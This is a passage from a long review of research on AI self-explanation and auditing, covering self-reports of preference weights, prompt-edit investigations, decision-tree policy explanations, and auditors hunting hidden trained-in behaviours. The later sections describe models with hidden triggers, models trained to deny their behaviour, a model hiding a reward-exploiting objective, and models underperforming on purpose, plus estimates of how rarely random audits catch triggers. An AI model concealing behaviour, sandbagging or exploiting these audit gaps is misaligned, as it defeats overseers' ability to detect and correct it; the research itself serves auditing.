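For the third row, the models trained on correct reports for 50 customers and then reported the weights for the other 50. The last two rows concern 100 new customers for whom the models had learned no preferences, so they had to rely on their own idea of, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on reports of instilled preferences also made the reports for these new customers much more accurate. This suggests that an overseer could train a model to report rules the overseer already knows, then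 ask it about rules that nobody chose.

The regression serves as an outside observer, fitted to 50 choices per customer, or 100 for the new customers. No report could score better than the regression, because the reports were scored against its estimates. The experiment therefore shows that models can state part of a rule that the researchers had already recovered by querying them. Plunkett and colleagues did not train another model on the choices to see whether it could state the weights as well.

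A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, gives an idea of how many choices the reports were worth. Suppose an observer sees *n* random choices and, for each attribute, averages how far the chosen option exceeded the rejected one. If the attributes vary independently and follow a normal distribution, and the model always obeys its weights, these averages correlate with the weights at about

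0.98 / √(1 + 6.9/*n*).

This gives .54 for three choices and .74 for nine. Error in the regression estimates makes the reports look worse than they are, and correcting for it raises the numbers of choices to about four and fourteen. Ten reports were thus as informative as three or four choices before training and nine to fourteen afterwards. One report might be nearly as accurate as the average of ten, and the trained models would then easily pass the equal-budget test. Real choices follow the weights less strictly, so the observer would need more of them.

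Plunkett and colleagues caution that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on choices may simply have given the models a tendency to describe themselves correctly. An overseer can use an accurate report either way, but would want to know whether the accuracy extends to other kinds of decisions, since they tested only choices that weigh several attributes against each other. For the preferences nobody had instilled, another model with similar ideas about Jean Valjean might have reported the weights just as well.

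Plunkett and colleagues cite the psychological precedent, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), for finding that people report the weights behind their decisions less accurately than some later studies suggest. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the same article among accounts that give less importance to a person's privileged access to their own mind. The highest correlation found so far between people's reported and actual weights is about .80, slightly above the trained models' correlation.

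### Learning to explain the effect of a hint

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an outside observer in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one of their tasks, Qwen3-8B answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and an explainer must say whether the answer would change without the hint and what it would be. They trained two explainers, a copy of Qwen3-8B and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on the same explanations of Qwen3-8B's behaviour. They describe their training sets in general as tens of thousands of example explanations.

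The Qwen explainer got both parts right 83.4% of the time and the Llama explainer 58.1%. Without training, Qwen got both right 8.9% of the time. In a second task, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's internal activations for a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with activations from the same sentence about Rome, and the explainers had to predict the effect on the output. Qwen was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

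Qwen's large advantage on hints is compatible with the tie on "Are you sure?" because the tasks require different information. Explaining a hint's effect requires knowing how Qwen would answer without it. Qwen can get that answer by silently working through the question, while Llama has to predict it, including any mistakes. The separate scores are consistent with this, since Qwen named the answer without the hint correctly 90.6% of the time and Llama 71.6%. An overseer could get the same information by deleting the hint and asking again, so here too the model's advantage over an outside observer is limited to what one more query would reveal.

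### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour, so the training examples end up describing an older version of the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, asked which version the trained model explains. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint, and trained the model on these fixed records. They also penalised the model for departing from its original answers, which reduced the change in behaviour but did not prevent it.

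The explanations fitted the model's new behaviour better than the old behaviour in the records. Where the two conflicted, the explanations agreed with the new behaviour 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling. When they repeated the experiment, the figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals that depend on who the user claims to be. When they removed the penalty, the behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

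To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained an outside observer on the changed model's explanations and behaviour. The hint experiment used about 12,600 questions for training. The observer started as a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B, so it was almost the same model as the changed one. It explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself.

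The training records did not have to come from the same model. Guo and colleagues replaced them with records from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but the explanations still matched Qwen's behaviour better than they matched Llama's.

In another test, the model also learned the answers to nonsense questions, such as which label an imaginary classification gives to a "sorvian crystal". It had been trained to explain the effect of hints using only real questions, but it correctly explained their effect on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had studied and 79.8% of new ones. A version of the model that had never seen any nonsense questions did no better than chance at explaining this behaviour. Because that version wasn't trained on the nonsense answers, the comparison doesn't show how well an observer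 trained on them would have done.

Guo and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model by altering activations at different points. In the model trained with the penalty, changes that affected the answer tended to affect the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the penalty and .20 in the original. The model trained with the penalty apparently reuses the computation behind its answers when it explains them, which would make the explanations change along with the answers.

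Coupling could save an overseer a lot of work. Developers retrain models often, and an observer trained on the old answers goes out of date each time, but a coupled model's explanations would partly update with its behaviour. The overseer would still need some new answers to check whether they had. The conditions for coupling are unclear. Guo and colleagues thought that the records must stay close to the model's current behaviour, but faster training moved the behaviour further from the records and strengthened the coupling. There was no coupling when they trained only a small set of added parameters. Each model learned to explain only one kind of change to its input.

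### Self-knowledge and similar models

Even without self-knowledge, a target model may predict its own answers better than an observer trained on them can. Similar models give similar answers, so a model can predict another's answers by working out what it would say itself, and no other model is as similar to the target as the target is. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a self-prediction advantage may come from differences in two models' training data or design. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the objection as a finding that models predicted themselves no better than this similarity would suggest.

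If the objection is right, a model closely related to the target should explain the target almost as well as the target explains itself. Li and colleagues provide a test by training several models to describe what kind of text activates a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of figures shows how well the models' descriptions of features they had not seen in training match existing descriptions. The second shows how well their descriptions of Llama's complete activations, a kind of input absent from their training, predict when those activations occur.

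| Explainer | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The predecessor did as well as the target. A much larger model from the same family did worse, but improved greatly when the researchers first matched its activations to the target's. Similarity clearly mattered more here than identity or general ability. But this task gives similar models a particular advantage, because the explainer receives the feature as a list of numbers from inside the target. A model that represents features differently first has to learn to interpret those numbers.

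Explainers more similar to the target also needed less data. With 1,024 features from each layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. An overseer with few examples would therefore benefit from training a copy of the target or a closely related model, if one is available.

Guo and colleagues' near-copy is a harder test for the objection, because it was about as similar to the target as an independent model could be and still did about ten points worse. Yet its errors also fit the objection. Its behaviour changed during training, and its explanations matched its new behaviour better than the target's. It seems to have been describing its own behaviour, and to have been right about the target wherever the two agreed. The objection is therefore probably correct about how self-prediction works, but the overseer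 still benefits from the advantage. If a model predicts its next answer by running its own computation, it will be more accurate than any model that runs a slightly different one.

What similarity doesn't provide is an understanding of the decision rule beyond what an observer could learn from the answers. Where researchers gave both sides the same evidence about broader behaviour, the target usually had no advantage:

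- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict how they would act in further tests. Their predictions correlated with the results at .19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached .28. Models also predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how changes to a prompt affect each model's behaviour. Each model was as good at judging such claims about the other as the other was itself.
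- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model's own explanations, and concluded that the explainer's general capability mattered at least as much.

Not all of these results favour more sampling. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the most resource-intensive method was running the model on newly generated scenarios, but its predictions had a correlation of only .14 with the model's behaviour in the actual tests. The model's own predictions reached .24 when it was given the exact test questions, so sampled answers to different questions can be less useful than a self-prediction. The exception was harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, where the new scenarios reached .56.

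Contrary to the negative findings, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies on a benchmark designed to separate self-modelling from outside inference. It also reports that performance does not easily transfer between tasks, which may be one reason other tests find no privileged access.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Binder and colleagues count a correct self-report as introspection if a stronger model given the target's training data would not make it. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, under which the process behind the self-report must be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same or less computation. They found that models judged their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is,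 no better than they judged other models' temperatures.

This stricter definition is close to an equal-budget test. If the third party is an overseer who can query the model, predicting the second letter of "Fuji" does not qualify, because the overseer can get the word with about the same computation. Reports of preference weights might qualify, since each report summarises many possible choices, but nobody has compared these reports with those of another model trained on the same choices.

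## Explanations built by editing prompts and rerunning the model

An overseer can explain a model's behaviour without asking the model about itself. If the model makes a strange mistake, the overseer can change one part of the prompt, run the model again many times, and see whether the mistake goes away. The explanation then summarises experiments that anyone can repeat. In the August 2026 paper *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues, working with Anthropic, describe CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system in which one language model runs these experiments on another.

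### From a mistake to an explanation

The target model first answers several thousand prompts 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the responses to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour in them is on a scale from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of the responses, Opus writes two questions. The first is why the model behaves this way. The second is a yes-or-no question about a single response, such as whether it contains a certain mistake, and it stays the same throughout the investigation so that the measurements are comparable.

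Opus then acts as the investigator and edits the prompt. After each edit, the target model writes 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes-or-no question for each one. Opus runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments, some to confirm a suspected cause and some to rule out others, and writes a report. Opus then scores how well the experiments support the explanation, from 1 to 10. Karvonen and colleagues average five of these scores and keep investigations with an average of at least 8. Because the same model investigates and judges, it may overlook the same things in both roles.

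One published investigation examined why Google's Gemma-3-27B misinterpreted a function called randomNum(max, min) when explaining an animation script. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly treated max as the upper limit.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake (%) |
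|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93 |
| Comment added to explain what max and min do | 73 |
| Parameters renamed upper and lower | 57 |
| Request to look for bugs | 43 |
| Parameters renamed range and offset | 20 |
| Only max renamed, to a | 17 |
| Parameters renamed multiplier and offset | 10 |
| Only min renamed, to offset | 7 |
| Parameters renamed a and b | 3 |

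The investigator concluded that the names max and min together make Gemma predict a number between two limits, and that this prediction overrides arithmetic Gemma has just done correctly. The rest of the script has no effect on this.

With 30 responses per edit, chance alone can easily produce a 10-point difference between two rows, but not an 84-point one, so the main conclusion is safe. The report is less reliable on a smaller point. It rejects the idea that Gemma avoids mentioning bugs to seem helpful, because the mistake persisted when Gemma was asked for bugs. But asking halved the error rate, which a reader of only the final summary would not expect. Karvonen and colleagues think many of the explanations are partly wrong or incomplete, and treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

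### One factor at a time

Pando's observers had to learn from random inputs. Choosing the inputs helps most when two possible causes normally occur together. Suppose all contractors who use the company archive work at night, all employees work by day, and the model has refused every contractor and approved every employee. Four simple rules fit these records, and an overseer can distinguish them with two chosen queries but not with any number of further records of the same kind.

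| Possible rule | Contractor by day | Employee at night |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse contractors | refuse | approve |
| Refuse requests at night | approve | refuse |
| Refuse only contractors at night | approve | approve |
| Refuse all contractors and all requests at night | refuse | refuse |

If 1% of real requests broke the pattern, half in each direction, an overseer would need about 730 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of each kind.

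A true explanation could replace the two queries. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that explanations in ordinary language let agents generalise correctly from recorded data in which the possible causes were perfectly confounded.

Gemma's mistake involves two factors of this kind, because programmers normally use max and min as a pair. The investigator separated them.

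| | Second parameter called min | Second parameter with a neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| First parameter called max | 87 | 7 |
| First parameter called a | 17 | 3 |

(Figures are percentages of responses with the mistake. The neutral name was "offset" in the first row and "b" in the second.)

Renaming either parameter removed most of the mistakes, lowering the error rate by 70 points for one and 80 for the other. If each name contributed separately, renaming both would lower the rate by 150 points, which is impossible, so the two names must mislead Gemma in combination. An investigator who started from the neutral names and changed one at a time would have seen increases of only 4 and 14 points, and might have concluded that the names hardly mattered. Changing one factor at a time can therefore miss a joint cause, depending on the starting point. The only sure way to find one is to test every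 combination, which takes 2ᵏ prompts for *k* two-valued factors.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, compared queries a model chose itself with random ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, tried to work out hidden rules of three kinds: short programs that process lists of numbers, rules for generating strings of letters, and a formula for comparing bundles of goods. With random examples, its answers stopped improving after about 10, even when it received 100. When it started with 10 random examples and chose up to 50 more queries itself, it kept improving. One rule produced strings with some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice that number of Cs. GPT-4o first guessed that the numbers of As and Bs could differ, tested strings with unequal numbers, and corrected itself when the system rejected them.

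The chosen queries were much less useful to other observers. A fresh run of GPT-4o given the same queries and answers did worse than the run that had chosen them. Llama-3.3-70B did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random examples, or slightly better. Part of the gap between the two GPT-4o runs may come from extra reasoning, since the run that chose the queries also stopped regularly to analyse its results and the fresh run did not. Still, an overseer who receives only a record of someone else's experiments may learn less than the investigator did, which is a reason to want a written explanation as well.

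### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues score explanations by whether they help an observer predict the effect of an edit. They take up to four edits from each investigation, two that changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and two that changed it by at most 15 points. The observer reads the original conversation and a description of one edit, then estimates the probability that the edit changes the frequency by at least 30 points. Edits without an effect are hard to recognise because the investigator thought they were promising enough to try.

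The score is the AUROC, the probability that the observer gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone. It did no better, scoring between 0.808 and 0.812, with any of three white-box tools that describe Gemma's internal activations.

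The target models' own explanations did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did, and gave the answers to five observers ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. No observer predicted the effects of edits better with these explanations than with the conversation alone. Any number of extra answers would therefore have been at least as useful as the explanations.

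This contradicts the gains that Mayne and colleagues found for frontier models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Mayne and colleagues' models explained decisions about rows of data, while the models in their own study explained odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. CHIVE also selects behaviour that surprised a capable reader, and a model that explains itself in plausible terms is likely to do badly on such cases. For example, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, which suggests that its position mattered more than its popularity.

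Karvonen and colleagues did not score the investigator's explanations in the same way. These explanations report the results of the experiments the observer has to predict, so a high score would only show label leakage. A fair test would use edits the investigator had not tried. For instance, the explanation of Gemma's mistake implies that the names "high" and "low" would cause many errors and "x" and "y" very few. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that an investigator's explanation predicts better than the model's own rests on the experiments behind the explanation, not on a direct comparison.

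An investigation also takes far more computation than asking the model. Testing 10 to 15 edits requires 300 to 450 responses from the target model, and Sonnet has to classify each one. The calls to Opus cost about $1.90 per investigation: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for checking the report. Karvonen and colleagues say that one judgement would probably be enough instead of five, and that Qwen3.5-397B can investigate successfully for less than a tenth of the price of Opus. An overseer who already suspects a particular cause needs only one edit and 30 responses.

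### Training models to predict edits

The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 edits to its prompts and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Each example showed the model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Binder and colleagues had trained models to predict their own answers to single prompts, whereas this training teaches a model what its answers depend on. Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so it could not simply have learned from a stronger model.

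Karvonen and colleagues then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. Some hints suggested an answer to an exam question, and others gave the user's opinion on whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly. The researchers asked each model whether it would have answered differently without the hint.

| Target model | Kind of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
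|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50.0 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam answer | 50.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50.0 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam answer | 59.0 | 72.0 | 79.5 |

(Accuracy in percent, calculated from the published error rates. Opus read the same conversations and had no special training.)

Training helped in all four cases, but only one trained model beat Opus. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered that the hint had mattered and Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered that it had not, so some of the improvement came from correcting a bias towards one answer. That correction cannot explain all of the improvement, because AUROC also rose, and a uniform shift towards yes or no does not affect AUROC.

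The training also carried over to new investigations, including some based on simulated conversations that test how a model behaves in risky situations. On each set, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. When Karvonen and colleagues put back the edits they had filtered out, many of which concerned behaviour with no clear mechanism, the trained models outscored Opus by 0.015 and 0.033. Evidently the trained models had learned some regularities in their own behaviour that a capable reader could not see in a single conversation. Another model learned as much from the same data, so this need not be introspection.

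The researchers acknowledge that these predictions have little direct use, because an overseer can run the edit instead. Explanations in the model's own words would be more useful, because they could mention a cause the overseer had not considered. Training on the investigators' reports produced such explanations, but they were unreliable. When asked why it had given an answer, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where that opinion had affected the answer and 82% of cases where it had not. Explanations from the trained models helped weaker observers predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with confident and often false details.

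### An agent's behaviour as a decision tree

An observer can also write explanations from recorded behaviour without designing any experiments. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, did this for agents that play simple games. They fit a decision tree that imitates the agent, and a language model puts into words the series of tests in the tree that led to an action. The tree chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in a rescue game, 78% in Pacman and 75% in a navigation game. They explain an action only when the tree agrees with the agent.

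In the rescue game, a medic and an engineer move through 20 rooms. Some pairs clear rubble and rescue victims as they find them, while others explore every room first. Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations by hand in situations where both strategies lead to the same next move. GPT-4 identified the explore-first strategy in 90% of cases when it was given the tests from the tree. It never did so when it was given examples of the agents' moves instead, because it assumed that rescuers would put rescue first. An explanation written from a few raw examples may therefore describe what the writer expected. The comparison somewhat favours the tree, which summarises many more moves than fit into a prompt.

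Each explanation covers only one path through the tree, which limits its use, as with Pando's rationales. When an agent that puts rescue first was about to reach its current goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted the agent's following move only 40% of the time from the tree-based explanation, compared with 75% from examples.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 29 people, mostly students. Participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They predicted more accurately with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on examples or the bare list of tests. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the tree-based explanations and a human expert's, but a study this small could easily miss a difference. As in Hong and Roth's experiment, practice may account for some of the gain over no explanation, though not for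 the advantage over the other explanations.

Participants also marked statements they thought were false, but their marks had no significant relation to the details the language model had invented. The invented details did not significantly reduce the accuracy of participants' predictions, perhaps because the description of the strategy mattered more. Participants also did not prefer the tree-based explanations to the example-based ones, which had led to worse predictions. In interviews, some said that one explanation had not matched the agent's strategy but that they had liked it at least as much as the other. People therefore need some way to check an outside observer's explanation against the agent's behaviour, just as they do with a self-explanation.

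### Causes that nobody thought to vary

A decision tree can use only the features that someone recorded. In the Pacman experiment, those features cover ghosts only within three cells of the player. If an agent reacted to ghosts further away, the tree would attribute the agent's moves to something else. The tree also learns only from situations that come up during play, so it cannot separate causes that always occur together.

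CHIVE's investigator can introduce factors that appear in no record, but only those it comes up with. None of the nine edits in the published report on Gemma's mistake changes the function's name, "randomNum", which may suggest a number between two limits. The name alone cannot cause the mistake, because renaming the parameters a and b almost eliminated it. The name could still be necessary, just as min is necessary for max to have its effect, but the report doesn't show whether it is.

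Karvonen and colleagues think a capable model will rarely fail to think of the right cause. They took four odd behaviours that three of the four researchers, with other colleagues, had explained in an earlier paper using a white-box tool. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes each time. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But there were only four cases, all with causes that researchers had already found and could describe. Investigations that never find the cause will usually fail CHIVE's final check and so be missing from its results.

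*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to widen the search for features that influence a model's decisions. A language model reads sample inputs, without the target model's responses, and suggests features to test. The system then adds each feature to the inputs or removes it, and checks whether the decisions change. The list then depends less on what the overseer suspects, but the system can still test only the features that the language model names.

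The target model's own explanation is another source of candidate causes. It doesn't need to be reliable for this purpose, because testing a suggestion takes only one edit and 30 responses, and it might identify a cause that the investigator would have missed. Nobody has measured how often explanations identify such causes.

It is often difficult to design an edit that isolates a suspected cause, as the researchers note in their online summary of *Would this change your answer?*. For example, an overseer may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt also changes the task, so if the behaviour changed, the overseer could not tell whether the missing signs or the different task was responsible. CHIVE also investigates only behaviour that appears in at least 30% of responses to some prompt in its sample, so it would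 miss anything the model does rarely or hides.

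## Auditors looking for a behaviour they have not been told about

CHIVE starts from behaviour that a model has already shown, and in the earlier experiments the observer always knew which decision to predict. An auditor may not know what the behaviour is or when it occurs. If a model gives harmful advice only when a conversation touches on fish, the auditor first has to discover that it gives harmful advice at all. Researchers study this problem by training an undisclosed behaviour into a model and checking whether an auditor, usually another language model, can name it.

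### Triggers that random queries miss

Many of these behaviours depend on a trigger, a feature of the input that sets them off. If a share *q* of inputs contains the trigger, one random query misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in 0.1% of inputs, an auditor who makes 1,000 queries has about a 63% chance of meeting it at least once. The auditor would meet it once on average, but more than a third of such audits would miss it. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 queries, and a 99% chance about 4,600.

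The formula also assumes that the model shows the behaviour whenever the trigger is present and that the auditor recognises it. Both assumptions can fail when the behaviour is subtle, such as a slight preference for one country's interests in policy discussions. If the model shows it in half of the triggered cases and the auditor notices one case in five, the effective rate drops to 0.01%, and the auditor has a less than 10% chance of noticing it in 1,000 queries. Seeing the behaviour once would still not tell the auditor what triggered it. And if the trigger is a made-up string that no ordinary user would type, *q* is practically zero and random sampling will almost certainly miss it.

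An auditor can ask a model about its own behaviour without including the trigger in the question. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a policy, such as taking risks in economic decisions, without describing the policy. The models could then describe it themselves. But in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) write that this ability is very limited when the behaviour depends on a narrow trigger. In July 2026 they published a method meant to overcome this limit.

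### Self-reports from seven models with hidden behaviours

Kutsyk and Zieliński used eight fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour, and the eighth was a control fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions with human-written answers.

SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report) trains a small set of extra parameters for each model. It first runs the model on up to 500 examples from its fine-tuning data and on the same number of neutral prompts. The average difference between the model's internal activations on the two sets gives a direction that should represent what the model learned. SAR then trains the extra parameters to complete answers to general questions about the model, such as an answer that begins by admitting that its replies are sometimes unusual. One term in the training loss keeps the activations close to the learned direction, and others keep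 the model describing the behaviour in English. Without the term that trains on ordinary English answers, a model that had learned to switch to French answered nearly every question about itself in French.

After training, the model answers 100 general questions five times each, in one sentence each time. None of the questions names a behaviour or a trigger. They ask, for instance, whether the model has unusual traits that appear only with certain prompts. GPT-5.4 mini judges whether each answer identifies the same specific kind of behaviour as a one-sentence description of the true behaviour. The answer does not have to name the right trigger.

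Kutsyk and Zieliński compare SAR with an introspection adapter, a method from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The adapter is trained only once, on hundreds of models with known behaviours, and then produces self-reports from models it was not trained on.

| When the behaviour appears | What the model does | SAR | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains a made-up marker | answers in French | 57 | 4 |
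| The prompt contains a French phrase | adds French phrases to an English reply | 30 | 100 |
| The task is to count words | phrases its reply as a request for cooperation | 9 | 0 |
| The prompt contains a personal aside in brackets | formats its reply as a computer terminal session | 17 | 75 |
| The conversation touches on the sea or fish | gives harmful advice | 77 | 10 |
| General questions | brings up German nationalism and Nazi-era history | 40 | 15 |
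| A particular system prompt is present | gives false answers | 73 | 16 |

(Figures are the percentage of individual self-reports that match the true behaviour, after a correction based on the labels of four people and two language models. Each correction rests on only about seven responses per verdict.)

The headline figures are higher because a question counts as a hit if any of its five answers matches. By that measure, SAR averaged 66% over the eight models and the introspection adapter averaged 39%. Asking the models without any adapter worked much worse, and the last three models in the table never reported their behaviour correctly. When Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated four of the experiments with Google's Gemma 4 12B, plain questions scored between 0% and 39%, and SAR scored between 40% and 89%.

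These hit rates overstate what an auditor should expect. GPT-5.4 mini was a lenient judge, and the majority of human raters confirmed only 64% of the matches it found. In a side test on the model that switches to French, a third method called Split Personality Training scored hits on 44 of the 100 questions, but none of its matching answers mentioned French. Counting only answers that mentioned French reduced SAR's hits from 90 to 85.

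Kutsyk and Zieliński saved each adapter at several points in its training and reported the version whose answers best matched the true behaviour on half of the questions. They tested it on the other half, which prevents overfitting to particular questions, but an auditor who does not know the behaviour cannot choose a version this way. For the French model, the chosen version scored 89% when answers written in French did not count. A second training run, read at a fixed point, scored 53%.

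### False reports and the missing comparison with sampling

The auditor also has to pick the true reports out of the 500. The judge labelled 29% of SAR's answers and 59% of the introspection adapter's as describing a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have. The raters put these figures at 35% and 59%. Where the introspection adapter missed the behaviour completely, as with the French marker and the requests for cooperation, at least 99% of its answers were confident false reports. A report can therefore be false even when many answers agree on it.

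Reports that identified the behaviour correctly were often wrong about what triggered it. For example, a report might correctly say that the model switches to French, but wrongly say that it does so when the user greets it in Spanish. An observer could check Pando's false rationales against the decisions they accompanied, whereas an auditor with a report like this knows what behaviour to look for but would test for it under the wrong conditions.

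Kutsyk and Zieliński did not test how well an auditor would do by sampling the models' behaviour instead, but their checks allow a rough estimate for two of the models, using 500 responses to match the number of self-reports. The model that gives false answers under a particular system prompt misbehaved in 0.7% of its responses to general questions without that prompt, so an auditor reading 500 such responses would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. The model with the fish trigger gave harmful advice in 2.9% of its responses to general questions, or about 15 in 500. These questions came from sets designed to expose misbehaviour, and a few bad answers would not reveal the pattern, but they would have given the auditor good reason to look further. For the French marker, 500 ordinary queries would have shown nothing, and SAR performed well there.

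But SAR requires the model's fine-tuning data, and an auditor who has the data can read it. In the French model's data, 30% of the examples show the marker followed by a reply in French. A random sample of ten examples has a 97% chance of including at least one of these, which would reveal both the trigger and the behaviour.

Self-reports are therefore useful here only if they go beyond the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that they do. The model that gives false answers was trained only on false answers to trivia questions, but the judge counted 420 of its 500 reports as describing a more general habit of saying untrue things. Raters accepted only about 30% of such labels across the three models in this test, so the true number is probably between 110 and 150. Someone who had read thousands of false trivia answers might have predicted the same habit, but nobody ran that comparison.

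Better evidence that SAR does more than summarise the data comes from Kutsyk and Zieliński, who trained an adapter at five stages of a model's training to switch to French. At the first two stages, when the model had hardly learned to switch, at most 8% of the questions produced a correct report. At the three later stages more than 50% did, although the data were the same throughout.

### Models trained to deny the behaviour

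Those seven models had not learned to conceal anything. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) introduced concealment to this research by training a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its outputs and to hide this objective. Three of four human teams detected the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 study used only one model, and the teams could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

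Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or inventing citations. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from synthetic documents that describe it. Many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked, especially those trained on documents, so the researchers trained them not to. Some models learned from conversations in which denials had replaced the admissions, while others were also penalised for the original admissions. Both methods made admissions much rarer, and adding the penalty worked better.

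The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat freely with the target model and had to submit ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, and Haiku audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user, because these behaviours appear in ordinary replies even when the model denies them. Training a model to deny a frequent behaviour therefore hides it from an auditor who only asks about it, but not from one who samples the model's answers.

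Behaviours that appear only in certain contexts were harder to find. In only 1 of 16 audits of one model did Haiku find its opposition to AI regulation, which appears when users discuss specific legislation. Success also depended on how the models were trained. For models that had learned from demonstrations and been penalised for admitting the behaviour, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

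Shenoy and colleagues used introspection adapters to try to get these models to report behaviours they had learned to deny. Two of the models had never admitted their behaviour under direct or adversarial questioning. With an adapter, 22% of one model's answers and 26% of the other's described the behaviour correctly. Across all 56 models, the adapter produced at least one correct report for 50. This is a weak measure of success because an auditor would not know which report was correct, and Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge the high rate of false reports as a limitation of their method.

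The reports also described behaviours better than their causes. Asking a replica of the model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* 100 questions revealed 16 of its 52 known behaviours with an adapter and 2 without one. None of the answers mentioned the objective behind these behaviours, which was to score well with the system that rated the model's outputs.

Two further models had learned to underperform on purpose, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an adapter, the models described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their self-reports, compared with 15.8% for similar models that do not underperform. The reports mostly named the wrong subjects and contained made-up passwords for restoring normal performance, in the format of the adapter's training examples. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless model of the same kind to compare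 with, and say the difference could come from an unrelated feature of the two models.
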